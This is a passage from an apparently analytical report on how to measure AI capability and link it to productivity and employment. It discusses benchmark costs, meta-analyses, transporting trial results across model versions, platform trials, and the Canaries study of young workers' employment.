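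The best available score can remain expensive even as the price per token falls. Anthropic charges for its models by the token, a word or piece of a word. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the price per million tokens of output fell from $50 to $40 with the new version. But *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) notes that Fable 5.2 produced almost four times as many tokens as the median competitor when it led Artificial Analysis's general index. Each task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 on average.

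If an employee costs $40 an hour, spending $26.54 on AI for a task is worthwhile only if it saves at least 40 minutes of her time. If the cost of achieving the same score fell 13-fold in a year, the AI would cost about $2 and would only have to save her three minutes. A scale that measures only capability would not show this change.

Failures also raise the cost of each acceptable result. The Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per freelance project. At the full $150 each, 240 projects would have cost $36,000 and produced 38 acceptable results, or about $950 per acceptable result, compared with the roughly $600 that clients paid people. The actual figure was lower because many projects finished under the cap, but a client would also have to pay someone to pick the 38 acceptable results out of the 240. With the same cap and Fable 5.2's success rate, spending on the model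 would be at most about $360 per acceptable result.

### Do scores predict performance at work?

There is little direct evidence, but METR's pilot, Hua's study and Google's trial compared pairs of models that also have test scores:

| Stronger and weaker model | Difference on tests | Difference when people used them |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 | 15.8% and 4.2% on the Remote Labor Index | 1.8 times as fast on one optimization task |
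| Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | 15.8% and 8.3% on the Remote Labor Index, and about 11 points on a coding test | No clear change in merged code |
| Google's customized Gemini and the standard version | About 5% on software engineering tests | 11–14% more code changes made with the agent |

The stronger model was at least as good in every row, so the scores seem to rank the models correctly, but they don't predict the size of the difference. A doubled score on the Remote Labor Index came with no detectable change in merged code, while a gain of about 5% on tests came with a clear change in how people at Google used the agent. Three comparisons on such different tasks can't establish a general rule.

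Lee (2026), in *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, argues that new ways of using AI can change the relationship between benchmark scores and performance at work, so a conversion rate estimated with chat assistants may not hold for agents. Lee proposes benchmarks that cover whole sequences of work and record how much oversight the AI needs and what it costs. Specialists in each occupation would define what counts as finished.

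For a whole economy, the relevant measure is the elasticity of output with respect to capability, the percentage by which output rises when capability rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues list it among the numbers that researchers need, but find little direct evidence for any value. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. To estimate the elasticity, they want records of which tasks people use AI for, linked to the output of those people's firms or industries and followed as models improve.

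Such an elasticity can't be interpreted without knowing the scale used to measure capability. Suppose a rise from 150 to 160 on Epoch's index increased a country's output by 1%. If capability is the index number itself, it has risen by 6.7% and the elasticity is about 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues instead define capability as e raised to the power of the index, so that each point is the same proportional gain, and the elasticity is then about 0.001. The economic facts are the same in both cases, so it would be clearer to report "1% more output per ten index points, starting from 150".

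They do make one rough estimate of this sort, for AI research only. Since coding agents appeared, each extra point on the index may have raised research productivity by about 9%. If so, ten points would make researchers 2.4 times as productive. But the estimate relies on reported gains among AI engineers, and METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge their own speed. AI research may also be unusually well suited to AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as optimizing code, from the "broad" ones that most of the economy needs. Narrow capabilities could improve quickly while broad ones lag, because a computer can check an optimized program more easily than a person can check a business plan. An index made up mostly of easily checked tests would then rise much faster than output.

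### Matching the scale to the question

| Question | Most suitable scale | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What could workers have been using in a given year? | Release date, with data on adoption | Doesn't measure ability |
| What would slower growth in computing power do to AI progress? | Training compute | Methods improve at an uncertain rate |
| Is a current model well ahead of the one in an old study? | Epoch Capabilities Index, with its date | The size of a gap depends on assumptions |
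| How long a programming job can a firm hand over? | Time horizon at the reliability the firm needs | May not hold outside software |
| How well can AI do a defined piece of office work? | GDPval, or samples of the firm's own work | Leaves out the rest of the job |
| Can AI deliver a finished product by itself? | Remote Labor Index | Covers few kinds of work |
| Which human abilities does AI still lack? | OECD indicators | Coarse and slow to update |
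| When will a firm find AI worth paying for? | Cost per acceptable result | Often omits the cost of checking |

A study of AI at work should report at least two capability scores for the model: one on a general index, so that later readers can compare the model with others, and one on tasks like those in the study. For a trial in customer support, a few hundred real complaints that experts have graded would be enough for the second score. If the researchers keep the complaints private so that developers can't train on them, they can test every new model on the same set for a small fraction of the cost of a new trial. They would learn whether the AI's own answers had improved, but not whether support agents had become more productive with its help.

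## Can results from older studies be carried forward to newer models?

Repeating every trial with each new model would cost too much, so researchers look for ways to estimate current effects from old results. All of these methods assume something about how the effect of AI changes as models improve.

### What does an average over many models describe?

*The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. It covers 45 papers on generative AI in real work tasks. Coupé and Wu could express the results of 41 papers as percentage changes in productivity, which gave 1,161 estimates. Their preferred average is a gain of about 17% on the tasks where people used AI.

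The average depends heavily on the method:

| How Coupé and Wu combine the estimates | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Every estimate counts equally | 26.2% |
| Precise estimates count more, and AI has one true effect everywhere | 1.5% |
| True effects differ, and estimates from one paper resemble each other | 16.7% |
| As in the row above, with a linear correction for publication bias | 7.4% |
| As above, with a squared correction for publication bias | 16.7% |

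Publication bias arises when striking results are more likely to be published. Imprecise studies tend to report larger gains, and the corrections use this pattern to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Coupé and Wu rely on the squared version of the correction, but the linear version cuts the average gain by more than half.

Even a perfect average of study results might not describe any existing system. Suppose three equally good studies find gains of 5% with a 2022 model, 15% with a 2023 model and 30% with a 2024 model. The average is 17%, which is wrong for all three models and provides no information about a 2026 model. Coupé and Wu recorded whether each study used ChatGPT, but didn't distinguish between versions of it in their analysis.

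When a meta-analysis sets stricter standards of evidence, its average can reflect older models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) notes that randomized trials in medicine take one to two years from design to publication, so the most rigorous evidence may concern models that hospitals no longer use. In Iacono's sample of 40 studies, the newest model in each study had a median age of 395 days in journal articles and 56 days in preprints, so a meta-analysis that admits only peer-reviewed work will tend to describe older models.

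That restriction applies to the largest recent meta-analysis. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 effects from 420 peer-reviewed papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The same researchers had found 0.64 in a 2024 meta-analysis of mostly older, non-generative AI. The average gain was no larger in the newer studies, even though the technology had changed almost completely. But the two sets of studies hardly overlap, so a change in the tasks could have hidden an improvement in the AI.

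### Adding the model to the regression

A meta-regression uses the differences between model vintages instead of averaging over them. In its simplest form,

effect in study i = α + β × Cᵢ + γ × Zᵢ + error,

where Cᵢ is the capability level of the model in study i, and Zᵢ describes the study, such as whether it took place in a laboratory. The slope β shows how much the effect rises with capability. An estimate for a current model comes from putting that model's score into the fitted equation.

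Merali's experiments also produced a slope, but Merali assigned the models at random. Nobody assigns models at random to published studies. Researchers use what is available at the time, and their choice of tasks and participants changes over the same years. In this invented example, a newer model adds 10 percentage points to the gain in both settings:

| Setting | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
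| Laboratory | 30% (4 studies) | 40% (1 study) |
| Company | 5% (1 study) | 15% (4 studies) |
| Average of all studies | 25% | 20% |

The overall average falls because researchers moved from laboratories into companies. In this example, including the setting in the regression would correct the problem. But if all the older studies came from laboratories and all the newer ones from companies, no regression could separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the model.

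Research on programming may have this problem. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined 16 estimates from 14 studies of programmers' productivity and found an average g of 0.33. The average was 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. The published variance implies that 95% of the true effects would lie between about −0.6 and 1.25.

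Maier and colleagues added studies in order of publication, and the running average of their results stayed flat from 2022 to 2025. They suggest that model capability may not be the main driver of productivity gains. The flat average is weak evidence for that, because a running average changes slowly. If ten studies average 0.3 and the eleventh finds 0.6, the average rises only to 0.33. Publication year is also a poor guide to which model a study tested, and the setting affects results so much that a shift towards real projects could cancel a gain from better models.

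Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA*, come closer to a regression on model vintage, though they study mathematics learning, not productivity. They date each intervention by the model it used or, if the paper doesn't name one, by the year it took place. The estimated effect was 0.42 for 2022, 0.52 for 2023, 0.40 for 2024 and 0.74 for 2025. The data are only 1.66 times as probable if the date matters than if it doesn't, which is too weak to settle the question. They also tested each study characteristic separately, so even a clear trend could have come from something else that changed over the same years.

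A more promising variable is how well the AI does the study's task by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people more when the AI alone was better than the people alone. This is also only a correlation, and just 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. But if every trial did so, a meta-regression could use a task-specific measure of capability instead of a general index.

Even a well-estimated slope may not hold for current models if they score far above any model in the data. Munger's objection applies here too, because the regression cannot show what happens at those scores.

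### Using one trial to update another

*TEA-Time* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for carrying a single result forward. Suppose a trial compared treatments A and B in January, and a firm wants to know the effect in July but has no July trial of them. If the firm tested other treatments in both months, those "anchor" trials may show how much effects changed between January and July.

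The method relies on an assumption called separability. In its simplest form,

average outcome under treatment a at time t = θₐ × Λ(t).

The first factor depends on the treatment and the people who receive it. The second, Λ, depends only on time and is the same for every treatment, so the effect at the new date is the old effect multiplied by Λ(new) ÷ Λ(old). For example, a holiday might double the clicks on every headline. If one headline normally attracts 2% of readers and another 1%, they attract 4% and 2% during the holiday, so the difference between them also doubles.

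Parikh and colleagues give two ways to estimate that ratio:

- **Replicated trials.** Researchers compare the same two anchor treatments at both dates and divide the later effect by the earlier one.
- **Common arm.** Researchers need only one group that appears at both dates, often the control group. They divide its later average outcome by its earlier one.

The common-arm strategy is usually more precise, because an average is easier to estimate than a difference between averages. But it assumes that only the date of measurement matters, so it fails if effects fade with time since the treatment. In simulations with fading effects, larger samples did not remove the bias in its estimates. They narrowed the 95% confidence intervals around the wrong value, so the share containing the true value fell from about 90% to just over 80%.

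Applying older results to newer models requires an assumption about how the old and new treatments are related. Parikh and colleagues prove that without one, the old data are compatible with any effect at the new date. Assuming only that outcomes change gradually isn't enough, because the range of possible effects widens with the time since the last relevant trial.

### A worked example

In a 2024 trial at a hypothetical insurance company, an AI assistant saved staff 10 minutes per claim. The company never repeated that trial, but it did test an AI tool for answering letters twice, and the tool saved 6 minutes per letter in 2024 and 9 minutes in 2026. Neither program had changed, so staff may have become better at using them.

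1. The ratio from the anchor trial is 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5.
2. The transported effect is 10 × 1.5 = 15 minutes per claim.

Separability could be wrong, for instance because practice helps more with letters than with claims. Let v be the largest number of minutes by which any of the effects involved departs from the shared pattern. Parikh and colleagues give a bound on the resulting error:

error ≤ v × (1 + ratio) × (1 + old effect ÷ old anchor effect)

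= v × (1 + 1.5) × (1 + 10 ÷ 6) = 6.67v.

The true effect then lies between 15 − 6.67v and 15 + 6.67v. This interval includes zero once v reaches 2.25 minutes (15 ÷ 6.67), which is less than a quarter of the original saving.

The bound is an approximation for small departures, and here it is conservative. In the exact worst case, the results of the old claims trial and the later letter trial were too high by v, the result of the earlier letter trial was too low by v, and the current effect on claims is v below the pattern. The current effect on claims is then zero when v is 3.6, since (10 − 3.6) × (9 − 3.6) ÷ (6 + 3.6) − 3.6 = 0.

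Neither threshold allows for chance error, which matters because the method divides by the old anchor effect. The transported effect would be 22.5 minutes if the letter tool had really saved 4 minutes in 2024, but about 11 minutes if it had saved 8.

### The test on headlines

Parikh and colleagues tried the method on an archive of 32,487 experiments by Upworthy, a website that showed visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same article and counted their clicks. They used the larger of the archive's two main subsets and left out about six months of data in which a technical fault broke the randomization. Because each experiment had its own headlines, they sorted the headlines into 50 groups by similarity and treated each group as a single treatment.

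Although the archive is large, they carried only two experiments forward. They transported each result to the other months of 2014 and compared it with the effect measured in those months. The table shows the correlations.

| Strategy | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Replicated trials | +0.97 | −0.87 |
| Common arm | −0.12 | +0.26 |

The replicated-trial strategy's estimates followed the measured effect closely in one case and moved in the opposite direction in the other. The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Parikh and colleagues took both the ratio and the measured effect from tests of the same two headline groups, and the method is useful only if it can use trials of *other* treatments. The common-arm strategy did use tests of other headlines, but its estimates hardly moved while the measured effects rose and fell.

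They also calculated how large a departure from separability would overturn each result. For the first experiment, under the replicated-trial strategy, a departure of about 2% of the control group's click rate would be enough. Click rates in the archive typically changed by about 15% from one month to the next.

### A new model is a new treatment

The insurance company's software stayed the same, but companies usually replace the models behind their AI tools. Parikh and colleagues assume that a treatment has no hidden versions, and each replacement breaks that assumption.

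A researcher could instead define the treatment as "the best assistant available at the time". This suits an official who wants to know what access to AI is worth now, whichever model provides it. The definition resembles the grouping of headlines, but that grouping works only if the mix of headlines within each group stays stable, while here the models are completely replaced by design. Λ(t) must then represent the progress of AI, and that progress must multiply the treatment's effect by the same factor in every job.

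Multiplying an older study's result by a ratio is unlikely to be accurate over long periods. If AI saved no time on a task in 2024 because it couldn't do the task at all, the method predicts no saving in 2026 either, since zero times any ratio is zero. It would therefore miss the savings on every task that only newer models can do. The method also can't turn a slowdown into a speedup. A ratio of 1.5 would turn the 19% slowdown in METR's first trial into one of about 28%, but the returning developers in the second trial seemed to work faster with AI.

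The common-arm strategy is also weak when the common arm is a group without AI. Suppose a claim takes 40 minutes without AI in both 2024 and 2026. The ratio of the two times is 1, so the method carries the old 10-minute saving forward unchanged, however much AI has improved. Better models change outcomes for the people who use them but not for the control group, which contradicts the simple form of separability. Replicated trials can still work because they compare differences between people with and without AI.

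The method is most credible when the gap is short, the jobs are similar, and the AI has the same function in both. A repeated trial at one customer support company might reasonably update an older result from another. The same trial would be a poor guide to the effects at a company whose new assistant issues refunds by itself.

### When the old model disappears

Researchers could avoid much of the difficulty of carrying results forward by including the same old model in every new trial. Each new model's effect would then be measured against the same baseline, and no participant would have to work entirely without AI.

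Companies retire models, which makes it difficult to carry older results forward. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) note in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that providers have kept many, but not all, old versions available for a time. That may be long enough to finish an analysis, but a permanent comparison needs years of access.

Researchers can keep using the same open-weight model because they can download a copy. They should run it themselves, since a version hosted by another company may change without notice. They would also need to preserve the interface, search tools and instructions used with it.

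Even a perfectly preserved model becomes a worse comparison over time, because workers used to newer models may refuse to use it or use it badly. Saving the old model's answers to a fixed set of tasks is easier than keeping the model itself and lets experts grade old and new answers together, but it can't recreate how people worked with the model.

### Trials that add arms

Medical researchers use a design called a platform trial to test treatments that keep changing. Its organisers add new treatments during the trial and drop those that show no benefit. The British STAMPEDE trial, which began in 2005, has added prostate cancer treatments in this way. The RECOVERY trial, which began in March 2020, did the same with drugs for people in hospital with COVID-19.

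RECOVERY also shows why it is safest to compare patients on a new treatment with control patients who joined the trial during the same period. In June 2020 it found that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator, and doctors then began to give it as part of usual care. Comparing patients on a drug added to the trial later with control patients from the first months would have made that drug look more effective than it was, because usual care had improved in the meantime.

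A platform trial of AI could work similarly. A company might randomly assign its support agents to the current model or the previous one. When a supplier releases a third model, the company adds it and later drops the oldest. Each model needs to overlap only with the ones released just before and after it, so the trial can continue after suppliers retire old models. METR's pilot, which compared two Claude models, could provide one comparison in such a series.

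Researchers can link comparisons between successive models by multiplying the time ratios. If model B cuts task time by 10% compared with A, and C cuts it by 8% compared with B, then C takes 0.90 × 0.92 ≈ 0.83 of the time that A took, a saving of about 17%. If each link is uncertain by 3 percentage points either way, a chain of four is uncertain by about 6, assuming the errors are independent. The chain also assumes that B's advantage over A would be the same for today's workers and tasks, which becomes less plausible as the chain gets longer. Unless one link compares people using a model with people working without AI, the chain shows only how models compare with each other.

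### Reviews that stay open

A published meta-analysis usually stays unchanged, even when new studies appear or old ones turn out to be wrong. Strohmaier and colleagues describe a widely cited one that reported large benefits of ChatGPT for learning. Six days after it appeared, other researchers published a reanalysis that found substantial publication bias. The journal retracted the original almost a year later, in April 2026.

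Medical researchers developed "living" reviews, which their authors update as new evidence arrives. An influential 2014 article by Elliott and colleagues described the method. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization took a similar approach to its treatment guideline, revising its advice as trial results came out.

LLAMA LIMA applies the idea to AI in mathematics teaching. Its authors search for new studies every two months and publish each update as a numbered version. The sixth version, from November 2026, added five studies and removed two. The authors had misclassified the control group in one, and the other had used another team's data without acknowledgement. The average effect fell from 0.57 to 0.52, so a reader who cites such a review should give the version.

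Vaccaro and colleagues use AI agents to do most of the updating. The agents follow citations to find new papers, decide which ones qualify and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had gone through 15,495 records and included 420 papers. A model from another company rechecked random samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full texts, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Agreement between two AI systems doesn't prove that either is right, and the researchers' own checks were small.

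The examples in economics are less formal. The online review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* summarises studies one by one, and its March 2026 version covers research up to that month. Imas's *Who Uses AI (and How)?* does the same for research on adoption, in a version that runs to February 2026. Both are narrative reviews, and *Toward Living Narrative Reviews* (2025) points out that researchers have paid little attention to how to keep such reviews up to date.

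Updating a review frequently shortens the delay before a study is included, but it doesn't change which model the study used. A living review that only adds recent papers to an average will still combine results from older and newer models.

### Ordering evidence by capability

A review can also arrange studies by the capability of the model they tested. The sample table below combines trials from earlier sections with others summarised in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*. The bands are approximate scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and "SD" means standard deviations.

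| Capability | Model | People and work | Compared with | Result | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 130 | GPT-3 | 5,172 customer support agents | Agents without the assistant yet | 15% more issues resolved per hour | 2025 |
| Below 130 | GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT | 444 professionals, writing tasks | No ChatGPT | 0.8 SD faster, quality 0.4 SD higher | 2023 |
| Below 130 | GPT-4 | 758 consultants, tasks within AI's abilities | No AI | 25% faster, quality 40% higher | 2026 |
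| Below 130 | GPT-4 | The same consultants, a task beyond AI's abilities | No AI | 19 percentage points worse | 2026 |
| Below 130 | GPT-4 | 640 small businesses in Kenya, five months | A business guide | No clear average change in revenue or profit | 2023 |
| 130 to 150 | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 16 software developers, own projects | No AI | 19% more time | 2025 |
| 130 to 150 | GPT-4.1 | 1,174 adults in Argentina, a business problem | No AI | Scores 0.8 to 1.2 SD higher, depending on education | 2026 |
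| Above 150 | Claude Fable 5 | Making a training script run faster | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.8 times as fast | 2026 |

Ordering studies by publication date would be misleading about which models are newer. The results on consultants appeared in a journal in 2026 but concern GPT-4, which is older and weaker than the models in METR's 2025 trial. A reader who searched for "2026 evidence" would find results for both GPT-4 and Fable 5.

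The results don't rise steadily with capability, because the work differs too much from row to row. GPT-4 alone produced a large gain, a large loss and no clear effect, so an average of the column would be meaningless. The table is better used to find the closest match to a particular question. A firm that wants to give consultants a current model can start from the GPT-4 rows, then test whether the new model still fails at the task GPT-4 failed. The table also has a gap at the top, since the only row above 150 compares two models and has no group without AI.

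## Can labour-market studies follow capability instead of the calendar?

The experiments described so far measure how AI changes the work of people who already have a job, but they can't show whether firms then hire fewer people. To find out, economists use payroll records and household surveys to compare occupations whose tasks AI can do with occupations whose tasks it can't. Most of these studies treat AI as if it arrived in November 2022 and hasn't changed since.

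### Comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT

The comparison starts from an exposure score, a number for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. Some of the most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve, and had people and GPT-4 rate them. In a common version of the score, a task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if that would require extra software. Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and a model could halve the time on three of them alone and on another four with extra software. The occupation scores (3 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10 = 0.5.

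A typical study then fits an equation such as

ln L = α + δ + β × E × Post + error,

where L is employment in an occupation in a given month and E is the occupation's exposure score. Post is 0 until ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. The term α allows for differences in size between occupations, and δ for changes that affect every occupation equally in a given month. The coefficient β is the extra change in employment in exposed occupations after the release. It measures the effect of AI only if exposed and unexposed occupations would otherwise have followed similar paths.

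In the equation, Post switches on once, so the first ChatGPT and the agents of 2026 count as the same treatment. If AI had no effect for two years and then cut employment in exposed jobs by 10% in the third, β would be about −3%, which was not the effect in any of the three years. The score E also doesn't change over time, so a task that AI could first do in 2025 counts either as exposed from the start or as never exposed.

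The start date is doubtful too. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes that several studies date the fall in hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI to 2022. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so something other than ChatGPT probably caused the fall, at least at first.

### The Canaries study and its versions

The best-known study of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), whose first author also worked on the call-centre study. It uses records from ADP, a US payroll company, on millions of workers, and sorts occupations into fifths by their exposure score. The title refers to workers aged 22 to 25, who may feel the effects of AI first. There have been three main versions:

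| | August 2025 | November 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data run to | July 2025 | September 2025 | June 2026 |
| Headline gap, ages 22–25 | 13% | 16% | 19% |
| More exposed group | Top fifth | Top fifth | Top two fifths |
| Less exposed group | Bottom fifth | Bottom fifth | Bottom three fifths |
| Controls in the headline | Changes at each firm | Changes at each firm | None |

The three headline figures don't measure the same thing, although they look like a steady trend. The first two come from a regression that compares exposed and unexposed jobs inside the same firm, so a firm that cuts all its jobs equally can't create a gap. The third, 19%, simply compares employment growth in more and less exposed jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Since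 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81, their employment in the more exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest.

The two earlier percentages were also slightly too high. In the November 2025 text, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a fall of 15 log points, which is 14%, because e^−0.15 is 0.86. The 16% figure matches e^0.15 − 1, which is the less exposed group's relative gain.

In an appendix to the August 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the original method to the new data, which allows a fairer comparison. The table converts their log points to percentages.

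| Gap for workers aged 22–25 | August 2025 version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 15% | 19% |
| Within firms, most exposed fifth | 11% (p = 0.02) | 5% (p = 0.26) |
| Within firms, second most exposed fifth | 10% (p = 0.02) | 12% (p = 0.02) |

The simple gap widened, while the within-firm gap for the most exposed fifth halved and lost statistical significance. The passage of time may explain this, but so may changes to the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had improved the matching of job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations, which affected about 30% of the sample, and they found that the within-firm results were the most sensitive to these changes. They now prefer the simple comparison because it requires no modelling choices. This is reasonable, but the simple comparison also picks up any growth in firms that employ few exposed workers,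 such as hospitals. The claim that the gap is widening therefore rests on the measure with the fewest controls.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), their summary of the new version, acknowledges that this sensitivity raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused. The summary also raises doubts about whether the results apply outside ADP's clients. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The gaps in the two sources were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differed most in education, health and public administration, partly because the survey's population weights changed.

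Some findings have held up across versions. Older workers show no gap comparable to the one among young workers, and pay has hardly diverged. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% across the sample. In the latest data, the gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring, since they were no more likely to leave or lose exposed jobs than other jobs.

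### Studies that found little

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) compares workers who used chatbots with workers who didn't, instead of relying on an exposure score. It links a survey of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, conducted in late 2023 and 2024, to official records of pay and hours. It finds no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the first version of the paper ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

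The Danish results are compatible with the Canaries results. The Danish records mostly describe people who already had jobs, whose pay and hours may not change when their employer stops recruiting juniors. The data also end in 2024, before agents spread. The disagreement is harder to explain for young workers. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025) reports that later studies of Nordic administrative records found little effect on them either.

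*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), from Yale's Budget Lab, compared how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole US labour market changed after ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed when computers and the internet spread. After 33 months, the mix had changed only slightly faster than in those earlier periods, and some of the change had begun before ChatGPT's release. But a problem confined to young workers would hardly show in a measure of the whole market. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so a 10% fall in their employment would lower the total by less than 1%.

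### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published a much larger estimate. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had on its 2005–19 path, or about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

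This design compares employment with an extension of its past trend, without an exposure score or a comparison group, so the result depends heavily on the trend's slope. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than the trend after 2019 even without AI, projected employment would now be about 1.1 million jobs lower, and three quarters of the shortfall would disappear. An ageing population or slower growth in university enrolment could plausibly slow employment growth by that much.

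The fall of 700,000 doesn't depend on the line, but it is measured from soon after the post-pandemic hiring boom. The institute's researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of that boom may explain part of the gap. They also found that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in industries where AI use is widespread, but barely changed in the broader economy. This comparison between industries is better evidence about AI than the 1.5 million, although the average includes the boom years, which makes later figures look low.

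### Rival explanations

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so their effects are easy to confuse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared AI exposure with a measure of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. Occupations sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Controlling for this sensitivity left the gap between the most and least exposed fifths at 18 percentage points. But the sensitivity measure uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software firms.

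Over-hiring after the pandemic would also produce a fall in exposed jobs, as firms shed the extra staff. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell back to near its starting point by November 2022. A correction should have ended there, but the fall continued for more than three years and has reached 30 points since mid-2020, so over-hiring can't explain most of it. Slower changes could, such as the pandemic's damage to schooling.

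Education is the most important control. Adding the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap from 18 points to 9. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as a range. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the control removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 is the better estimate. If graduates' job prospects worsened for another reason, 9 is better. The employment data can't distinguish between these explanations.

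The evidence on remote work differs between datasets. Managers may find it harder to train juniors who work from home, and jobs that people can do at home also tend to be exposed to AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that the link with AI nearly vanished once they controlled for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted the same equation to ADP data, the link with AI grew stronger and the link with remote work disappeared. Lambert and Schindler also defined "junior" by the seniority of the role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined it by age.

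*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that the within-firm decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and accepts that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. A study that treats November 2022 as the start of AI's effects attributes the whole fall to AI.

### What AI could do and what people use it for

Eloundou and colleagues' scores describe AI's potential to affect work, but they don't measure whether workers use it. Anthropic's Economic Index, first released in early 2025, measures use of Claude by matching conversations to O*NET tasks and counting them. It also separates "automative" use, in which Claude does the task, from "augmentative" use, in which Claude helps a person do it.

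The Canaries study used this distinction and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of automative use, with no clear pattern for augmentative use. The figure was 8% with later releases of the index, from September 2025 to April 2026, so the finding persisted through a year of changes in how people use Claude.

A potential score describes the AI available when the tasks were rated, although researchers can rate the same tasks again for each new model. Each new data release updates a usage score, but the change may have little to do with capability. The March 2025 release covered only Anthropic's consumer apps, while later ones added use by companies through their own software. An occupation's score could therefore rise if its employers signed contracts with Anthropic but stay flat if they chose OpenAI.

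Job losses can also cause the AI usage that is supposed to explain them. A firm that freezes hiring for budget reasons may have its remaining staff use Claude to do the work juniors would have done. An analyst would then see high automative use alongside falling employment and might blame AI for the freeze. The Canaries study has this problem because it uses usage scores from 2025 to explain employment changes that began in 2022. A potential score from early 2023 avoids it, because the people who made the score couldn't have known what would happen to jobs.

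Old potential scores can also match actual AI use about as well as new ones. Dominski and colleagues compared several scores with a survey of how many workers in 141 occupations used generative AI between August 2025 and May 2026. The 2023 scores by Eloundou and colleagues had a correlation of 0.73 with actual use, about the same as a new score that allows for reasoning models and agents. The 2023 scores count tasks that needed software nobody had built yet, which may help explain why they still correlate with use.

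### Letting exposure rise with capability

A capability-linked design gives each task a difficulty on the same scale as the models. An occupation's exposure at time t is then the share of its work that lies within reach:

E(t) = sum of the weights of all tasks whose difficulty is at most C(t),

where C(t) is the capability level of the best available model and the weights are shares of working time. The variable Post disappears from the regression, because exposure itself now changes with each release.

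Here is an invented example with two occupations and a scale like Epoch's index:

| Occupation | Task | Share of time | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Answer routine questions | 50% | 135 |
| Support agent | Look up orders and issue refunds | 30% | 150 |
| Support agent | Settle unusual complaints | 20% | 180 |
| Accountant | Write standard letters | 20% | 135 |
| Accountant | Reconcile accounts across systems | 60% | 150 |
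| Accountant | Resolve disputes with clients | 20% | 180 |

Suppose model A is released with a capability of 140, followed by model B with 155. Suppose also that every 10 points of exposure eliminates 1% of an occupation's original jobs.

| | Before A | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, support agents | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Exposure, accountants | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Employment, support agents | 100 | 95 | 92 |
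| Employment, accountants | 100 | 98 | 92 |

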